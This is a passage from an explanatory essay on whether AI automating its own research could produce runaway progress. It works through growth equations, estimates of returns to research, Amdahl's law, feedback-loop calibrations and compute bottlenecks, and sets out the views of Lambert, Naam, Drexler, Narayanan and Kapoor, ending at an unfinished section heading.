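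Recent trends are consistent with computing power doubling each time *A* does. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software efficiency doubles about every six months, and the computing power in large training runs has grown at about the same rate since 2010. But investors paid for much of that growth in the hope of future profits. For the economic loop to work, better AI has to earn enough to keep funding purchases of computing power. This gets harder as the sums grow, and Chan and colleagues write that the leading companies are already spending a larger share of US output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program combined.

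*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these effects in one model. The model's economy has a network of research sectors, in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software could speed up chip research, and better chips could let AI systems do more software research. This is the technological feedback loop. The model also has an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

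Their condition for explosive growth is that the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. A sector that couldn't accelerate alone might do so with help from the others. So an *r* below 1 in software research would rule out acceleration through better software alone (with AI researchers growing in step with *A*), but not through software, chips and revenue together.

In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, a singularity occurs within six years if AI does all software research and automation in the other sectors is only 5%. This suggests that robots wouldn't have to take over most of the economy first. But full automation of software research is a demanding assumption, and the simulation doesn't predict when it will happen. Like the simpler equation, the simulation also extrapolates from past research to a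 period in which research would be far faster than anyone has observed. The result is therefore better evidence that the loops could reinforce each other strongly than of when a singularity would happen.

Davidson and colleagues also examine bottlenecks, here meaning tasks that hold up research until AI can do them. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Chan and colleagues cite this result to support their own case, but acknowledge that there is little data on which tasks will be hardest to automate or how much those tasks would slow everything else.

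## The case that AI speeds research up without a runaway

Computer designers have a formula for how much a few slow tasks can hold up everything else. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, works for research as well as for computers. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

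Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI speeds up half of the work tenfold. That half now takes 5 days and the other half still takes 50, so the project finishes in 55 days, about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would still take 50 days, so the speedup can never be more than twofold.

The untouched half now takes up 91% of the project's time, so making the AI even faster would hardly help. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's report on how its staff use AI agents, predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will likewise take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. On this argument, AI does speed up research, but the speedup can't keep growing while some of the work remains beyond what AI can do.

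The share of research that AI doesn't speed up is also shrinking, and each time it halves, the maximum speedup doubles, from twofold at 50% to fourfold at 25% and eightfold at 12.5%. If the share halved every year, research could double its pace every year even though people always had something left to do. This is why Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't rule out explosive growth if automation keeps advancing quickly. But the last tasks to be automated will presumably be the ones that AI does worst, so the share may not keep halving at a steady rate. Researchers also spend some of the remaining time waiting for experiments to finish on busy computing clusters, and a more capable assistant wouldn't shorten that wait.

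Amdahl's law can also understate the gain, because it treats the mix of tasks as fixed. When coding with AI takes almost no time, a team may build five versions of an experiment instead of spending a week arguing about which one to build, a benefit that a calculation of the coding time saved would leave out.

### Lambert on losses in the loop

In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that a runaway requires models that can keep improving themselves, a bigger improvement in each round than in the last, and no loss of efficiency along the way. Lambert expects models to become central to AI development, but with so much friction that progress will look closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve in hindsight.

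One source of friction is that agents do best when they have a single number to improve, such as a model's error in predicting text. Lowering that error doesn't necessarily make a model more useful to people, and a leading model has to be good at many things at once. Lambert says over 90% of the challenge of post-training is in the last 1–3% of performance, especially if the model mustn't get worse at other tasks. A-Evolve-Training, the system that ran a model's post-training by itself, finished about 1% behind the best human entry on its leaderboard, within the range where Lambert says most of the difficulty lies. A leaderboard score is also a single number, so the result doesn't show how well the system would have handled many goals at once.

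Lambert also doubts that companies can make good use of huge numbers of agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four working at once. Some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but few could think up 300 useful tasks every day, and Lambert expects AI systems that manage other agents to run into the same problem. Copies of similar models also tend to try similar solutions. A final friction, which Lambert considers minor, is that people decide which projects get computing power, and they are unlikely to set aside billions of dollars' worth of it for AI to use entirely on its own.

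Lambert accepts that AI is speeding up research, and predicted in March 2026 that the year would feel like a huge step. But Lambert denies that the acceleration will continue, and expects AI to refine the current way of building models without finding the next one.

Losses alone don't rule out a runaway, though. The growth equation already accounts for crowding through λ. Even with λ at 0.5, progress would accelerate if β were 0.4, because *r* would be 1.25. Lambert doesn't estimate λ or β. The argument is strongest if extra agents eventually add almost nothing, because λ then falls toward zero as their number grows.

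The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disputes the point about single numbers. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he lists several measures that track general ability and that a computer can check, including how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen and how many open mathematics problems it can solve. Narrow research has also had broad results. Researchers developed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to beat the best translation systems, and it turned out to be good at generating text and images too.

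One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't game. Patel replies with a study he commissioned of public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. In that study, better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and the data improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially. This suggests that AI researchers can make much of the progress without outside experts. AI also already does some of the filtering. But the study doesn't fully answer Wu's objection, because people still had to decide what counted as good data.

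### Naam's estimate that the loop is too weak

In his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He uses the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and calls his calibration of it tentative.

In a simplified model, a loop with a strength of 1 means that a 10% improvement in AI leads to research that yields another 10%, and so on without end. Naam's estimate corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. The first 10% then yields another 1% to 2%, the next round yields a fraction of a percent, and the total settles at roughly 11% to 12.5%.

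The argument behind the number is that real research is harder for AI than benchmark scores suggest, that much more AI activity produces only a little more research, and that even a steady pace requires exponentially more resources. Naam's October follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), cites Anthropic's statement that more powerful AI has been key to *maintaining* the current pace. In his September essay, Naam also saw no sign that progress was speeding up. He therefore denied that AI progress was accelerating or would start to run away, although he expected it to stay extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology.

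His most striking evidence comes from OpenAI, where researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per person but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. That is about 7% more experiments for each doubling of tokens. Agents may not account for all of that increase, since OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew.

Even so, the comparison probably makes the loop look weaker than it is. Most researchers used agents only modestly at the start of 2026, so even a huge multiple of that use didn't add a huge amount of labor. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human effort. Agents also did a lot of work that doesn't increase the number of experiments, such as monitoring training runs and fixing broken infrastructure. Several teams saw attendance fall at their help sessions for researchers, and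 one team stopped holding them.

OpenAI's data support the first premise better. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares newer data from OpenAI and Google with forecasts based on METR's "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. For an 80% success rate, extrapolating from benchmark scores gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September. Naam calculates that this was 133 times the figure for real work inside OpenAI and 177 times the figure for Google, which puts them at about 12 and 9 minutes.

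The size of this gap depends heavily on the 80% requirement. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. At a success rate near 50%, their time horizon is therefore a matter of hours. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks researchers hand over may be impossible. If more than a fifth were, no AI could reach 80% at any task length. But agents do perform unevenly across tasks, which fits Amdahl's law. Udinmwen reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running trained models.

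Naam's claim that progress wasn't accelerating has held up worst. In November, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found a clear acceleration, most of which it attributed to AI. Naam objects that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence. The critic Eryk Salvaggio raises the same problem in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), and adds that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to go public. These objections are good reasons to want the data published, but they aren't evidence that progress didn't accelerate.

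The acceleration is still consistent with the estimate of the loop's strength, because a limited boost would also look like acceleration while it was happening. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas take roughly this position. According to the blogger Noah Smith's summary of their work in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI progress has sped up, but each unit of it has required more research spending.

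A better reply to Naam is that he measured a loop in which people still do essential work. They limit how much the rest of the loop can gain, so the loop could become much stronger once they are no longer needed. Naam answers that diminishing returns would remain even if AI did all the research. They would, but the estimates of *r* that Chan and colleagues use already include them, and the central values of those estimates are above 1. Both sides accept that research gets harder, but they disagree about how much. On present evidence, Naam's estimate describes the current loop better than it describes a fully automated one.

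Naam's October essay extends the argument to very large groups of agents. He accepts that more agents can solve many problems faster, but finds that they help much less in solving harder ones. In the experiments he cites, the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as the number of agents grows. Naam shows results for 100 agents and then extrapolates the curves to a billion, far beyond what his limited data can readily support.

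A month earlier, OpenAI had used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Lambert had written that it would be nearly impossible to direct 10,000 AI workers at one problem, so the result counts against that claim, at least in mathematics. It doesn't show how much the last few thousand agents contributed. It also may not extend to AI research, because a computer can check a proof with little compute, while the only sure test of a new training method may be a large and expensive run.

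### Drexler on improvement through many tools

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, disagrees mainly with the usual picture of a single AI rewriting itself, and less with the conclusion. Drexler's *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes a process that spreads across many specialized tools and the people who use them. For each kind of neural network, researchers once worked out by hand the gradients, the calculations a training program uses to adjust the network. Software then took over this work without any system redesigning itself. The change made neural networks practical for far more people and helped start the boom in deep learning.

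Many such tools are now improving at once, and often they are AI systems that benefit from the research they speed up. Drexler expects capabilities to accumulate gradually and their gains to compound. He writes that removing one bottleneck brings only a small change, but "breaking all of them would mean a revolution".

Amdahl's law shows how gradual improvement could lead to a late jump in research speed. Imagine that research consists of five tasks that take equal amounts of time, and that each new tool makes a different one ten times as fast. After the first tool, research goes 1.2 times as fast. The second raises this to 1.6, the third to 2.2 and the fourth to 3.6. The fifth raises it to 10, so most of the speedup comes with the last tool.

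Drexler expects research to be comprehensively automated eventually, and even expects a "superintelligent future". He does not deny that AI research is accelerating or that the acceleration can continue, but he rejects the idea of a sudden leap by one system that improves itself alone. His view fits the case for a limited boost only as long as some important bottlenecks remain.

People who expect a faster change can accept most of this and still disagree about the timing. In the network model of Davidson and colleagues, improvement is also spread across several research sectors, yet growth can become explosive. The work may also be less spread out than Drexler suggests. Lambert sees two or three companies pulling ahead with the best models, and a new release from one of them could ease many bottlenecks at once.

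### Narayanan and Kapoor on AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that faster research in a laboratory doesn't automatically bring faster change elsewhere. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool whose effects depend on how people develop and adopt it, rather than something like a separate species. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

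Two limits matter most in their account. Developers have to test many products in the real world, and safety restricts how fast they can do it. A driverless car company, for example, has to learn from mistakes on real roads but can't put thousands of untested cars there to learn faster. Organizations then have to change how they work before they get much benefit. In their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect human and organizational change to limit the pace of social transformation more than AI's capabilities do.

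*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), by the philosopher Dan Williams, distinguishes three claims that people often hold together: that AI will soon speed up its own development dramatically, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will then transform the world very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly dispute the third and leave the first partly open. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk from July 2026, Narayanan says their framework holds unless recursive self-improvement or something similar causes a sudden break. Even then, he doesn't expect any milestone inside a company to put everyone out of work overnight. The November statement by Kapoor and colleagues lists the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the things society needs evidence about.

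Narayanan is more skeptical about progress in the laboratory. In a reply to an Anthropic chart on automation, he argues that handing tasks to AI isn't the same as automating the whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. Many software companies already have AI write nearly all of their code. They release new versions somewhat faster, but Narayanan finds it unclear whether their users are much better off. He expects AI research to go the same way, with AI taking over every task people can specify and people doing the essential but hard-to-define work in between.

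Narayanan also points to a "production-progress paradox" in science, where individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures. If everyone relies on the same few models, their ideas may become more alike and make this worse. He thinks it is probably too early to tell whether AI companies will have this problem.

However, ordinary software development may be a poor guide to AI research. A software company's success depends on what its customers need, and more code may not help them. An AI company can measure each new model's capability, so it can tell more directly whether automation has led to progress. METR's finding suggests that it has at Anthropic. Narayanan also considers the human bottleneck good because it helps people stay in control. If companies keep people involved partly for that reason, competition could push them to stop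 before AI does the work as well as people do.

An AI company can use a new model in its own research long before hospitals or schools adopt it, and most of that research needs no road tests or clinical trials. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore wouldn't stop acceleration through software alone, and it could leave other institutions further behind what AI can do. But it would weaken the economic feedback loop, because companies that earn less from their models have less to spend on chips.

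## Whether AI can outpace the rising difficulty of new ideas

Naam agrees with Chan and colleagues that AI research gets harder as it advances, but they disagree about how quickly. The growth equation represents this with the returns to research, *r*, which must be above 1 for fully automated research to keep accelerating through better software alone. Most estimates of *r* for AI lie between about 1 and 2, but nearly all are too uncertain to show whether the true value is above 1.

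### Measuring the returns to research

The simplest method is to divide one growth rate by another:

$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

Here $g_A$ and $g_R$ are the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort. If *A* doubles every year while research effort doubles every two years, *r* is 2. The formula follows from the growth equation when both quantities grow at constant rates, because effort then has to rise just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty.

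In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tried this method and more elaborate ones on several fields. In the US economy, productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 and research effort grew by 5.15% a year, so *r* was about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues had estimated about 0.32 from the same data.

Erdil and colleagues then checked whether the number of researchers explained productivity at all. They couldn't rule out that λ was zero, which would mean that extra researchers made no difference. The number of researchers and productivity had risen together so closely that they could learn only about as much about λ and β separately from 67 years of data as from three unrelated observations. The estimated ratio is still 0.27, but it can be used to predict what more researchers would achieve only if researchers caused the past growth, which is a reasonable assumption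 that the data hardly support.

For AI, Eth and Davidson based their guess of 1 to 4 on these estimates:

| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (probably 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The first five estimates come from Epoch AI. For the last, Eth and Davidson divided the typical yearly improvement across many kinds of algorithm, 28%, by the roughly 7% yearly growth in US programming jobs and computer science degrees. They advise treating this result with particular caution. Only the first two rows involve the kind of neural networks used in today's AI, and the figure for reinforcement learning measures savings in data, not computing power. Eth and Davidson also allowed for improvements in post-training and in capability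 that the estimates miss, and thought either might double *r*. Without these allowances, *r* is only 1.4 and 1.6 in the two most relevant fields.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) added an estimate for language models. Using published papers to measure research effort, they found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. Language models had the highest value, with a 90% interval from about 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two fields extend well below 1, in one case to 0.38. Chan and colleagues use these estimates.

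Papers are a poor measure of effort in one field because researchers borrow ideas from other fields. The transformer, for example, uses shortcuts between layers that owe a lot to work on image recognition. Ho and Whitfill also tried company data. Since late 2022, OpenAI's computing power had grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They guessed that computing power made up two-thirds of research spending, so overall effort grew about 3.2-fold a year while algorithmic efficiency tripled. That makes *r* about 0.96.

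Changing the measure of effort moves the estimate for language models from 1.9 to just below 1. The company figure is probably too low, because OpenAI also builds on academic research, where effort has probably grown more slowly. None of these figures accounts for a fixed supply of experimental compute, which would lower them.

How fast progress would accelerate depends on the difference between λ and β, so even a precise value of *r* wouldn't determine it. Chan and colleagues use averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which is the opposite of crowding. If λ were 0.7 and *r* stayed the same, the pace would take about 32 months to rise tenfold, instead of the 17 they calculate. Researchers often can't estimate λ and β separately, as with the data on the US economy.

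The growth equation may also fail at the speeds in question. Economists developed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. Taken literally, it implies that enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill object that experiments take time and that some discoveries depend on earlier ones. An *r* measured on a few thousand people may therefore be of little use for predicting the progress of millions of AI researchers.

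### How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing

Estimates of *r* also depend on $g_A$, which is hard to measure. By one count, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had fallen about 700-fold by 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Estimates for newer models are mostly higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the evidence on AI, cites a range of 2- to 6-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, estimates about 9-fold a year for the models with the best algorithms, with a range of 3- to 40-fold.

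Anson Ho, a co-author of several of these studies, reviews the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The central estimates range from 3- to 20-fold a year. Ho's own best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2- and 50-fold, though Ho says the guess might change from day to day.

Some of the disagreement is about scope. The best-known threefold estimate covers only pretraining, the phase in which a model learns from raw text, while Ho's tenfold guess also covers post-training. Developers publish little about how much computing power they use for post-training, so outsiders can't measure that part well.

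The methods are also unreliable. One is to pick a level of capability and track how much training compute models need to reach it. Few models reach any given level, so a single pair can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, which would imply a gain of more than 200-million-fold a year. The other method fits a statistical model to many systems at once. A 2024 study that used this method, which Ho co-wrote, assumed that all companies had equally good algorithms at any given time. Whitfill later argued that this assumption could make the study's estimated growth rate wrong by as much as a factor of nine.

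A 10-fold gain per year amounts to about 2.1 times as many doublings as a 3-fold gain. With the same growth in research effort, *r* would therefore be about 2.1 times as high, and the estimate from OpenAI's data would rise from 0.96 to about 2.

However, Ho doubts that all of the measured gain comes from better algorithms. A 10-fold gain each year would amount to a millionfold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, but their designs aren't different enough to explain that. Better training data probably accounts for much of the gain, and some of that data comes from larger models. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Those figures exclude the compute used for the larger model, so they make *A* look higher than it is.

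Some of the gain may also come from using old ideas at a larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compares modern transformers with LSTMs, the older network design they replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a small training run of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times as large. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. By the paper's accounting, the switch to transformers explains 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and a better balance between model size and data explains most of the rest.

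If that is right, companies got much of their measured progress by spending more on training, which made two existing ideas more valuable. Estimates of *r* attribute these gains to researchers, so they would be too high if the stock of chips stopped growing. But the result depends on extending the trend across five orders of magnitude, and it ignores post-training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests another explanation, that companies kept buying more chips, so researchers looked for ideas that work best at large scale. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers might look for different ideas and find them.

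One of Ho's corrections, faster efficiency growth, raises *r*, while the other, dependence on scale, lowers it. On balance, Ho came to think a software-only intelligence explosion was less likely than before, but still possible. Ho estimates a roughly 15% chance of the extreme case, a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within a year.

### A threshold for the feedback loop

These estimates concern a future in which AI does all the research. The nine economists also estimate how strong the loop is now, while people still do part of the work. They multiply three terms:

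$$\text{loop strength} = r \times \frac{\text{gain in research effort}}{\text{gain in capability}} \times \frac{\text{gain in capability}}{\text{gain in } A}$$

If the result is above 1, AI progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips. The last two terms together measure how much a gain in *A* increases research effort. In the fully automated case, doubling *A* doubles research effort, so these terms multiply to 1 and the result depends only on *r*.

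**Returns to research.** The economists set *r* at about 1. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and that the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments each roughly triple too. Because both inputs grow at about the same rate, the estimate hardly depends on how companies divide their spending between them. The economists leave out the growth in computing power for running AI systems that do research, which was probably small until recently. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

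**From algorithms to capability.** This calculation uses steps of 2.7-fold increases in effective compute. The economists estimate a gain of 4.5 ECI points per doubling, which is equivalent to about 6.5 points per step.

Nobody has measured how much gains in AI capability add to research effort, so the economists calculate how large the effect would have to be. With the other two terms at 1 and 6.5, the loop sustains itself if each ECI point adds more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

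To roughly estimate the actual figure, the economists compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. There was no clear evidence then that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported a roughly fourfold uplift. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold uplift over the same period.

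A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. Suppose a company hires enough people to improve its models by one ECI point. The better models add 9% to research effort, which eventually raises *A* by 9% and capability by another 0.59 points. The next round adds 0.35 points, and the total gain approaches 2.4 points. The feedback more than doubles the effect of the hiring, but progress would slow again if the company stopped adding people and chips.

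The multiplier grows quickly near the threshold, reaching 5 at a strength of 0.8 and 10 at 0.9. AI progress could therefore speed up a lot before the loop can sustain itself. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic in November therefore doesn't show that the loop has crossed the threshold.

The figure of 0.59 could easily be too high or too low. The economists think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold. On the other hand, the threefold growth in *A* comes from the study that covered only pretraining. The table shows the strength of the loop for other values of the uplift and the growth in *A*, keeping the growth in research effort the same.

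| Uplift over 16 ECI points | *A* grows 3-fold a year | *A* grows 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2-fold | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 4-fold | 0.59 | 1.2 |

The lowest value is within Naam's range of 0.1 to 0.2, and the highest is above the threshold. But combining the highest estimates of *r* and the uplift probably exaggerates the loop. A tenfold gain that includes recent post-training should be compared with a measure of effort that includes the recent surge in AI labor, which would lower *r* again. The uplift in engineers' tasks also overstates the gain in research effort, since research needs computing power as well as labor.

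The economists think the gain per point has been rising, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If most of the gain came with the last few points, the loop is now stronger than the average over 16 points suggests. The economists don't rule out that the loop will soon cross the threshold, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably getting close. In their note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

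Another way to estimate the missing term suggests a weaker loop. If companies divide their research budgets efficiently, the term equals γ, the exponent relating a model's capability to its value as a researcher, times the share of research spending that goes to running AI models. Older estimates imply a γ between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach the threshold, companies would have to spend about half of their research budgets on running AI models if γ is 0.3, and all of their research budgets if it is 0.15. A share of 10%, chosen only as an illustration, would give a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2.

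This method also has problems. The estimates of γ combine two separate studies of older models, and a company that hasn't yet adjusted its budget to what its models can do will spend too little on them. Still, the method suggests why full automation could matter so much. If research needed only AI labor, the same values of γ would give a strength of about 1 to 2.

All of these calculations cover only the software loop and leave out the chips that revenue from better models could pay for.

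### What laboratories could publish

AI companies have much of the information needed to improve these estimates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists what the economists would like them to release.

| Unknown | Data requested |
|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Training compute of models since 2024, including post-training, and efficiency gains at several scales |
| Growth in research effort | Staff numbers by seniority and by type of work, and total research spending with an index of input prices |
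| Importance of each input | Spending on people, data, experiments and running AI models for research |
| Research effort gained from better models | The share of technical advances that AI produces, AI's results on real training problems, and randomized trials of more capable models |
| Whether labor can replace experimental compute | Trials that give teams random amounts of each |

Trials with whole research teams would be expensive, so the economists suggest using AI labor in place of human labor, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Ho and Whitfill also favor experiments, because they think analysts have already learned most of what they can from the existing data. But only an organization with enough computing power for a leading model could test whether an idea works at that scale.

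A breakdown of research spending would require no experiment, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report one. The share spent on running AI models might be the most useful figure, since it would help to estimate both *r* and the missing term. OpenAI says AI coding takes up 100 times its earlier share of research compute, but the economists found no public figure for the share itself.

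## Whether limited computing power will hold automated research back

A company that automates its research can get more AI researchers by making its software more efficient, but that doesn't give it more chips. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, because nobody can reliably work out on paper how a change in training will affect a large model. A company could therefore end up with millions of AI researchers waiting to run experiments. Past estimates of *r* don't show how serious this would be, since they mostly come from years when companies were adding both people and chips.

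### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. A power company can burn gas instead of coal, but a haulage firm can't replace its trucks with extra drivers. Research labor and experimental compute could be either. Extra labor saves compute if it goes into designing experiments more carefully, but it saves much less if every idea eventually has to pass a test that uses a lot of compute.

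The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more compute per worker. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

A standard formula combines labor, *L*, and experimental compute, *E*, into research effort, *R*. If both have equal weight, it is

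$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Suppose labor and compute both start at 1, and labor then rises to 100 while compute stays at 1. If σ is 2, the formula averages the square roots, 10 and 1, and squares the result, 5.5, so research effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, it averages the reciprocals, 0.01 and 1, and takes the reciprocal of that average, so research effort only about doubles. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *E*, so research effort rises 10-fold.

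| Elasticity, σ | Research effort with 100 times the labor | Research effort with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30-fold | No limit |
| 1 | 10-fold | No limit |
| 0.83 | 6-fold | 32-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0 | No change | No change |

When σ is below 1, a fixed supply of compute puts a ceiling on research effort. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a σ of 0.83, at which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That rules out unlimited acceleration, but a year's progress would still take only 12 days. The ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1, reaching about 500-fold at 0.9, so a company might not notice it for a long time.

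The elasticity also affects how large *r* must be for self-sustaining acceleration. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work this out for a company whose AI can do all of its research and whose stock of chips is fixed. If σ is above 1, the usual condition that *r* must exceed 1 still applies. If σ is exactly 1 and the inputs have equal weight, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only about 41%, and *r* must exceed 2. If compute instead has a weight of two-thirds, Ho and Whitfill's guess for its share of OpenAI's research spending, *r* must exceed 3. Their central estimates of *r*, 1.2 to 1.9, fall short of both thresholds.

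If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because a fixed team of people could then have produced an explosion without help from AI.

### What companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies had doubled their compute per employee each time labor's relative price doubled, σ would be 1. The estimate is 2.58, which means that compute per employee rose about sixfold with each doubling of the relative price. By this measure, labor and compute are strong substitutes.

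But the largest models also grew enormously, so nearly full-size experiments needed far more computation. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, replacing raw compute with the number of these experiments a company could run. They estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

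The same purchases can support opposite conclusions about whether computing power can replace labor. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the price of a single operation falls to a tenth of what it was, while the largest models come to need 1,000 times as many operations. A full-size experiment then costs 100 times as much. Suppose also that companies spend a growing share of their research budgets on compute. Measured in operations, compute has become cheaper and companies are buying more of it, as they would if it could replace labor. But if compute is measured in full-size experiments, companies are spending more on it even though its price has risen, which suggests that they can't do without it.

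Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is right. The data for raw compute are better. However, if raw compute were the right measure, adjusting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the estimate, but the adjustment changed it completely. The result also depends on how they calculate the price of compute, and another method lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89.

The estimate based on full-size experiments stays near or below zero in all of Whitfill and Wu's checks, but it depends on a rough assumption. They had no figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio that the news outlet The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed. If it did change, the estimate could be badly wrong. Both economists later contributed to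 *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their findings inconclusive.

Another reason for caution is that the data come from a period when compute per employee was rising. Automation would lower it, because labor would multiply while the number of chips stayed the same or grew much more slowly. The formula assumes that σ is the same in both situations, but companies that found good uses for extra compute won't necessarily find good uses for extra labor.

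AI companies spend heavily on experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% of this went to the final training runs for its released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that the share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies.

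These figures are approximate. The OpenAI estimate relies on press reports about investor documents, which included projections for the end of the year. It also measures spending, and a dollar spent on experiments probably buys less computation than one spent on a final run, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

A company with a budget like OpenAI's in 2024 couldn't do much about a shortage of experimental compute by postponing its next model. Canceling all of that year's final training runs would have freed about $500 million, only 11% of the $4.5 billion OpenAI spent on everything else. That $4.5 billion would have paid for only nine more rounds of final runs, so the number of ideas such a company can test depends mainly on how small the tests can be.

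### Whether small experiments are enough

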